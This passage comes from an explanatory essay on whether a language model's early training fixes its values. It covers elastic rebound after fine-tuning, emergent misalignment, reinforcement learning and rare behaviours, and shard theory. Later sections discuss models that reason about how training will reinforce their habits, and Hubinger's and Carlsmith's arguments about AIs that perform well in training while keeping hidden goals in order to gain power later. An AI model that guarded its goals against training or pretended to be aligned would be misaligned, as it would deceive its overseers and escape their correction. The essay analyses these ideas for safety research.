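where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training data and Δ is the loss of fit to each. This has the same form as the law for two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. Suppose a model had 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 billion of post-training. Further training that worsens its fit to pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token would then worsen its fit to the post-training data by a full bit, which on average halves the probability of each token in a well-behaved reply.

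Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model moves away from its pretrained state less easily than it moves back. They fine-tuned base models, saving three checkpoints from each run, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but in some cases the gap was below 0.001.

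This is weaker support than it looks. The two directions use different answers as targets, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply be more predictable. A network might also return easily to any state it has recently left, whether or not pretraining produced that state.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more post-training falls back faster. The researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better but dropped more quickly before the decline slowed, and they ended up worse than models with less. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

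The spring analogy explains the quick fall but not the lower end point, because a spring stretched further still returns to the same length. Perhaps the models with more positive training had learned to distinguish positive from negative text more sharply, and so learned from the negative examples more efficiently. Those examples also trained the models directly towards bad behaviour, so moving that way is not necessarily a return to pretraining. The effect of longer pretraining may be another case of overtraining, which researchers explain without reference to the relative sizes of datasets.

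The assumption about data sizes has a deeper problem, which is that it ignores the order of training. If a compressor weighted everything by size, the post-training data in the example above would get a weight of one part in a thousand, and LIMA's 1,000 examples could hardly have produced an assistant. Their effect could be explained if a chat prompt marks out a separate context where post-training supplies most of the relevant data, but pretraining would then supply little of it, and its overall size would no longer explain the pull.

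A direct test would reverse the relative sizes of the two stages, giving a model a short pretraining and a much longer post-training, and then train it further on new data. If relative size determines which behaviour persists, the model should return to its post-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues did not try this. They acknowledge that they have not tested elasticity throughout pretraining and post-training, and that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

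*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes a rebound but ties it to how narrow the target data are. In this theory, new training exerts a driving force on the model, and the model's existing state exerts an opposing force whose strength depends on that narrowness. Two post-training datasets of the same size could therefore differ in how easily later training undoes their effects.

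Bach and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 ordinary instructions, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Their experiments give a sense of how far a model drifts under harmless training.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Typical gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

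Examples with the largest gradients also moved the models' outputs closest to those of the base model, as elasticity would predict. But these examples were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike a chat model's usual long replies. A model that learns to answer in one word may lose its refusals along with its other long replies, without any particular tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. Even after training on the worst examples, the Llama model's outputs remained much closer to those of the original chat model than to the base model's, and both models still blocked more than four-fifths of the harmful requests.

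### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of post-training can push a model into new behavior, which should not happen if post-training were only a weak influence that the model strongly resisted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, such as praising violence or suggesting that AI should rule over people.

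The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in each example asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the broad change did not appear, even though the code was the same. This fits the idea that fine-tuning needs little information to select a character. A malicious assistant would be likely to write insecure code unprompted, while a helpful teacher would be likely to write it for a class.

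*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives some evidence from inside the model. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters that became stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

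Small amounts of training can shift a model's dispositions a long way in either direction. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of elasticity, because a chat model that becomes more malicious in general is not returning to the average of its pretraining text. It also gives little support to the idea that early training fixes a single disposition, because even late, narrow training can change which character the model displays.

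### Does heavy reinforcement learning reach deeper?

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but developers now run much longer reinforcement learning. For example, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by applying GLM-5.2's post-training recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Training on this scale may create something new, or it may only bring out what pretraining had already put there.

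This question can be tested more cleanly in chess than in ordinary language, because each step offers few choices and a computer can check them. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to a billion weights on human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions.

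One possibility was that reinforcement learning merely sharpens existing preferences. In mathematical terms, the new probability of each move would be proportional to a power of the old one:

π_new(move) ∝ π_old(move)^α, with α above 1

If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an α of 2 turns them into about 78%, 20% and 2%. The top move becomes more likely, but the order never changes, so an unlikely move can't become the most likely one. This formula fitted the results only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, training also lifted correct moves with an initial probability below 5% into the top three.

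On hard puzzles, the training also made the model's most likely wrong move even more likely in many positions, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. This may be because the same habits had earned rewards on easier puzzles. As a result, the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt rose steadily, but in the larger models the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

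Making a rare move more common can have little effect on the success rate over many attempts. If a puzzle needs one move and the model finds it 5% of the time, 16 attempts already succeed 56% of the time. A model can therefore still make a move that is "nearly absent", and whether training seems to have created an ability depends on how thoroughly one tested for it beforehand.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a given budget of attempts and computing. They say post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within that set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. Whether developers use demonstrations or rewards does not determine which of these happens.

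For reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model, Li and Liu write the new odds between two responses a and b as

log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + (R_a − R_b)/β

where p is the old probability, q the new one, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a occurs 0.1% of the time and b 50%, and only a earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.2, a remains less than a third as likely as b at the end of training. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 44 times as likely. A modest change in the penalty can therefore decide whether a rare tendency stays rare or takes over, and the tendency seems to appear from nowhere.

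The definition is useful, but it has no natural threshold. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% will probably not appear in 16 attempts but will almost certainly appear in 10,000. Researchers who sample different numbers of times could therefore disagree about whether the same training run created the behaviour or elicited it.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning needs at least a little existing ability to build on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on artificial arithmetic stories whose content they controlled completely. After pretraining on problems with up to 10 steps, reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems the model had already mastered made its answers more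 reliable but did not extend the range of problems it could solve.

They also varied how often pretraining included simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to the new setting, even on the hardest problems, when these made up 1% of the data, but failed when they made up 0.1% or none. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar limit in general-purpose models learning chess. Their progress under reinforcement learning stalled, and a thousand worked examples from a stronger model did not help, possibly because pretraining had included too little text about chess.

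More reinforcement learning did not erase the effects of pretraining either. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, whereas a loss of plasticity would have made them improve more slowly. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model with a billion weights that learned mathematics.

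All of these results concern skills. A model that knows more chess has an advantage that further practice can build on, but an early tendency to flatter or deceive may not work the same way. The results on rare behaviour may carry over more directly. If rewards can turn a correct move with a probability below 5% into one of the model's most likely choices, they can presumably do the same for an unusual way of cheating.

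### Models that reason about their own training

An early tendency could also last because the model acts to protect it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that occasionally considers, unprompted, which of its habits training might reinforce, and chooses its actions accordingly. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. Such a network could keep its disposition even if it were fully plastic, because it would behave well in training and the updates would have nothing to correct. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning arose during reinforcement learning, so late training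 may have produced a habit that can protect earlier dispositions.

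## How far does the comparison with childhood and imprinting hold for AI values?

The comparison with childhood suggests that a language model's values form early and then become difficult to change. Some of the reasons this happens in animals and people also apply to language models, but several do not.

| | Animals and people | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What closes the window | Maturing inhibition, molecular brakes and, in part, learning itself | A falling learning rate, and early features that leave later ones little error to learn from |
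| Who controls the rate of learning | Mostly the body, though drugs or darkness can sometimes raise it | The developer |
| Can early input be replayed? | Only roughly | Yes, exactly |
| Can an earlier state be restored? | No | Yes, from a saved checkpoint |
| What early training produces | Visual features, an attachment, a first language | Features, concepts and a range of characters to imitate |
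| Later experience compared with early | Usually far more | Usually far less |

The biggest difference is that developers can revisit the early stages of a model's training, whereas nobody can return a cat to its fourth week. A developer who suspects that a model no longer responds to new data can raise the learning rate, train on the early data again or return to a checkpoint. Each option has drawbacks. For example, returning to a checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since, and a high learning rate can damage skills as well as unwanted dispositions. An early disposition in a model would therefore be permanent mainly in the sense that the drawbacks of removing it are too great.

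The balance of early and late experience is also reversed in language models. Someone who lives to 80 has 15 years of later experience for every year before the age of five. For Olmo 3, even a long run of preference training would use only about 1/590 as many tokens as pretraining, equivalent to the last seven weeks of an 80-year life. Tokens are a crude measure, since post-training data is more concentrated. Still, a tendency from pretraining may survive preference training because there was so much more pretraining, not because it came first. The result in Wiesel's monkey is more surprising, because closing one eye for nine days affected its cortex, and the effect was still there after four years.

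Imprinting also needs very little experience. A gosling can imprint on the first moving object it sees. Each step of Pythia's pretraining averaged the gradient over about 2 million tokens, so a single text could not easily have as much influence.

Quintin Pope, a researcher who writes about how people and AI systems form values, described another difference on the podcast AXRP (2023). The brain's reward circuitry works throughout life, while a language model mostly learns to predict text first and receives rewards at the end, as if a person had no rewards until after childhood. A child learns what kindness is while other people react to how kind the child is, whereas a language model has read about kindness and cruelty millions of times before anyone rewards it for either. Pope pointed to experiments that bring human preferences into pretraining as a way to narrow this gap.

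### Is a value more like a visual feature or a label?

In the image experiments, missing visual features caused lasting harm, while wrong labels were easy to correct. The implications for AI values depend on whether a value is more like a visual feature or a label.

Opposite values often use the same knowledge. To deceive someone reliably, a model has to represent what is true and what the other person believes, and it needs the same knowledge to inform them. This overlap would help explain why training on a few hundred examples can change a model's apparent motives.

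Pope gave a reason to think that values also resemble features. In his account, people's values lie both in which plans they prefer and in which plans they tend to think of at all. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters. The plan of having the building explode so that her body flies out never occurs to them, so they don't need to reject it.

Training can reverse a model's preference between two plans by rewarding the other plan, so the preference looks like a label. The options the model generates look more like a feature, because they depend on everything it has learned about how people behave. Tice and colleagues call something similar an "alignment prior", the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular character to play. But if post-training can pick a different character, it can change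 many of those options at once without rebuilding the underlying features.

A learner also needs a concept of something before it can value it. In a private message that Pope quotes in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, the researcher Alex Turner argues that a person who never thinks about the spread of their genes can't come to value it, however often evolution rewards it. Lollipops and other people are easy to value because children form those concepts early. A model with no concept of a user's long-term interests could not care about them either, and this would be a deficit like that of the networks trained on blurred images. However, pretraining text covers nearly everything that people write about, so in its concepts a language model is more like a kitten raised with normal vision than one deprived of it.

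Imprinting suggests a third possibility, that a value is like a pointer. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explains this with ducklings in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from the time of GPT-3. A duckling has no detailed idea of what a mother is and follows a simple rule, roughly "my mother is the first thing I saw". If the first thing it saw was a person, learning more about ducks won't correct the mistake. A model might similarly want to do what its developers want, but identify them by a bad rule, such as "whoever is typing".

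Further training, rather than further information, could still correct such a rule. Chicks that lived with a new object came to prefer it, although the old preference sometimes returned. An AI that had imprinted this way might need many examples in which the old rule led to the wrong action, and developers would have to check whether the rule came back.

Late in training, the habits that determine which options a model considers could be harder to correct than how it chooses among them. Tests that offer two prepared answers would not detect those habits.

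### Childhood or evolution?

Pope's interest in childhood began as an objection to comparing AI training with evolution. Evolution selected people for how well they spread their genes, yet people do not generally pursue that goal. Some researchers infer that an AI trained on a precise goal could also end up pursuing a different one.

Pope replies that evolution never acted on anyone's values directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and these shaped each person's values during their life. Gradient descent directly changes the network that makes the decisions, so it is closer to one person's learning than to evolution. Human learning also provides more evidence than human evolution, since billions of people have grown up but the species evolved only once, and researchers can still observe and experiment on people who are learning.

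Pope once thought that about 60% of the evidence on how training shapes an AI's values should come from human learning and 4% from evolution. He later added that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" towards results from machine learning. In a footnote to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), he says that human learning may not be very informative, only more informative than evolution, which he considers an extremely low bar.

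None of this implies that values form early. Pope's example is a person who grew up with dogs, loves them, and would be unlikely to wipe them out after becoming immensely powerful. This is a reason to expect values to survive an increase in ability, but not necessarily further training. Pope describes a person's values as reflecting what they have found rewarding in life so far, and he stresses that people never stop training. On this view, last year's experiences shape a person's values too. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a language model's values to follow its most recent rewards.

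### How an early value could shape later learning

Pope and Turner's shard theory gives early values more power. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke.

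An early value can reinforce itself by helping to select the experiences that shape later values. In *Shard Theory*, an overview of the theory, a baby learns to reach for a red lollipop, so it tastes more lollipops, and each taste strengthens the habit.

A simple calculation shows how much this could slow down correction. Suppose a model can act in two ways, a and b, and chooses a with probability p. If it learns by following the gradient of its average reward, the log-odds of choosing a change at a rate proportional to

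p(1 − p)(R_a − R_b)

where R_a and R_b are the rewards. Suppose b earns a reward of 1 and a earns nothing. If the model chooses each half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If an early habit makes it choose a 99.9% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, so learning starts out 250 times more slowly. The model has lost no plasticity. It just hardly ever tries the action that would earn a reward.

This mechanism requires that the learner's behaviour affect the data it learns from, as happens in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary pretraining. If shard theory is right, the formative period for a language model's values might therefore be the start of reinforcement learning, which the model enters with habits from pretraining.

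Developers can also get round the problem by training the model directly on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The push towards that behaviour is then proportional to the strength of the bad habit. Nobody can do this with a person, who has to perform an action before being rewarded for it.

Some critics doubt that an early value would stay in control. Turner wrote a story about an AI that learns to value diamonds while still unsophisticated and keeps valuing them after it becomes much smarter. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that only some of the AI's shards would concern diamonds, and that nothing in the story shows why those should win once the AI starts to reflect on itself. Turner answers that by then the AI would be acting to stop its values from drifting. But he agrees that it may be hard to get the right value to form early, and calls this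 one of the main ways the story could fail.

### Hubinger on high and low path dependence

Hubinger's talk is about path dependence, or how much the route through training affects the resulting model. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, and what a model learns along the way affects what it can become. If it is low, similar runs converge on much the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

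There is some evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, on exactly the same data, some copies generalised very differently from others, which suggests high path dependence. The evidence for low path dependence comes from "grokking", in which a small network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing general for a long time and then settles on an exact method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought that either, or a mixture of the two, was possible.

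His use of the term covers random differences between runs as well as the order of the data. It also concerns how models behave outside training, so the path would not matter if two networks ended in different basins but behaved the same on every input.

Low path dependence would make early training less important, but it would not make the result safe. If training always finds the simplest solution, good early values give no protection when that solution is bad. Hubinger thinks it could be, because there are few ways for a model to have exactly the goals its developers intend, but an enormous number of other goals could lead it to cooperate during training so that it can pursue them later. A model needs only one of these goals, and many are simple to specify. The main consideration against this outcome is speed, because a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals has to work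 out what they want each time.

### When training has nothing to correct

A tendency can also last because training never produces evidence against it. In the formula above, if R_a and R_b are equal in every training situation, the rate of change is zero whatever the value of p. The tendency then stays the same, even if it would be simple to change and the model is fully able to learn.

CoinRun, a simple computer game, provides a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, and the agent learned to go right. Developers can correct this by moving the coin during training. If they move it in only one level out of 10,000, the average push towards getting the coin is no longer zero, but it is 10,000 times weaker than if they moved it in every level.

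Hubinger is most concerned about a case in which moving the coin would not help. A model that understands it is in training, and has a goal that extends beyond training, might behave as its developers want so that they have no reason to change that goal. It would do this wherever they put the coin. Since almost any long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour, training would not favour one goal over another. Hubinger concludes that the model's goals would have "crystallized" as whatever it happened to pick up early on. Models such as GLM-5.3 do now sometimes consider how training will affect them.

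In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated a roughly 25% chance of AIs scheming, meaning that they perform well in training in order to gain power later. His estimate assumes that developers use basic methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. But in a section called *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, he doubted that an AI's goals would stop changing completely once it started scheming.

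Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts their brain, strengthening whatever they did just before stacking well. The altruist tries as hard as possible, hoping that the machine will improve only their skill. Carlsmith suspects that they would end up loving well-stacked bricks. In people, skills are mixed up with tastes, impulses and habits of attention, so it is hard to train one without changing the others. If the same is true of AI systems, a model that only pretended to have good values could gradually acquire them.

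Carlsmith also considers a looser version of the claim, in which the goals change somewhat but stay close enough for pretending to be worthwhile. For example, an animal-rights activist who worked in a factory farm for decades to earn money for the cause might become hardened to the animals nearby and still donate the money at the end. Carlsmith finds this version more plausible but is unsure how large the changes would be.

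Another objection, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, uses Hubinger's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If every long-term goal produces the same behaviour in training, then nothing keeps the model's goal from changing. A model that wanted paperclips could drift into wanting staples without its score changing. A model that expected this would also have less reason to pretend, since its good behaviour would no longer protect its goal.

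A lack of correction is therefore not the same as protection. Weight decay illustrates the difference, because at each step it multiplies every weight by

1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 0.1, a weight that nothing else maintains would shrink to about 5% of its size in 100,000 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, more typical of post-training, it would keep 99% of its size after 10,000 steps. An unused tendency could thus fade during pretraining but survive post-training almost untouched. A goal that actively drives the model's good behaviour is not unused, though, so decay alone would not remove it.

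There is also some direct evidence that a value can fade even when later training doesn't contradict it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, these models scored 77%, compared with 40% for models trained on questions and answers. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, and the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples.

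The paper's list of contributions nevertheless describes the gains as surviving conventional fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The value also came from a small amount of extra training on a finished model, and something a model learns throughout pretraining could be more durable. But the experiment does show that later data can weaken a value without opposing it. A tendency lasts only if later training neither corrects it nor disturbs the weights it depends on.

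### Would lasting early values be good news?

How far the comparison holds depends on which values come first. Hubinger described a hopeful case in which a model acquires the right goals before it understands that it is in training. By the time it could pretend to have those goals, it would gain nothing from pretending, and further training would not change them. He thought this unlikely for complicated goals. Early in training, a rough version of a goal is usually good enough, so gradient descent improves performance more by adding to the model's knowledge of the world, including how training works, than by refining the goal.

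Developers can try to improve those odds by including good examples in pretraining data. If this works, mistakes in the examples could also last. The safety text that made OLMo-2's refusals harder to remove also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and a developer who discovered this late would have wanted the text's effects to be easier to undo.

If values are easy to change, whoever trains the model last has the most influence over them. Before release, the developer can remove a bad tendency with a few hundred well-chosen examples. Once an open model is released, anyone could train it further and might remove a good tendency just as easily, perhaps by accident. For example, fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened models' refusals.

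Developers would like a model's values to be easy to change while they are still finding out what those values are, and hard to change afterwards. They can try to arrange this because they control the training data and the learning rate in a way that no parent can. But a bad tendency that looked the same as the intended one in every test would go uncorrected while it was easy to change, and would then become harder to remove.
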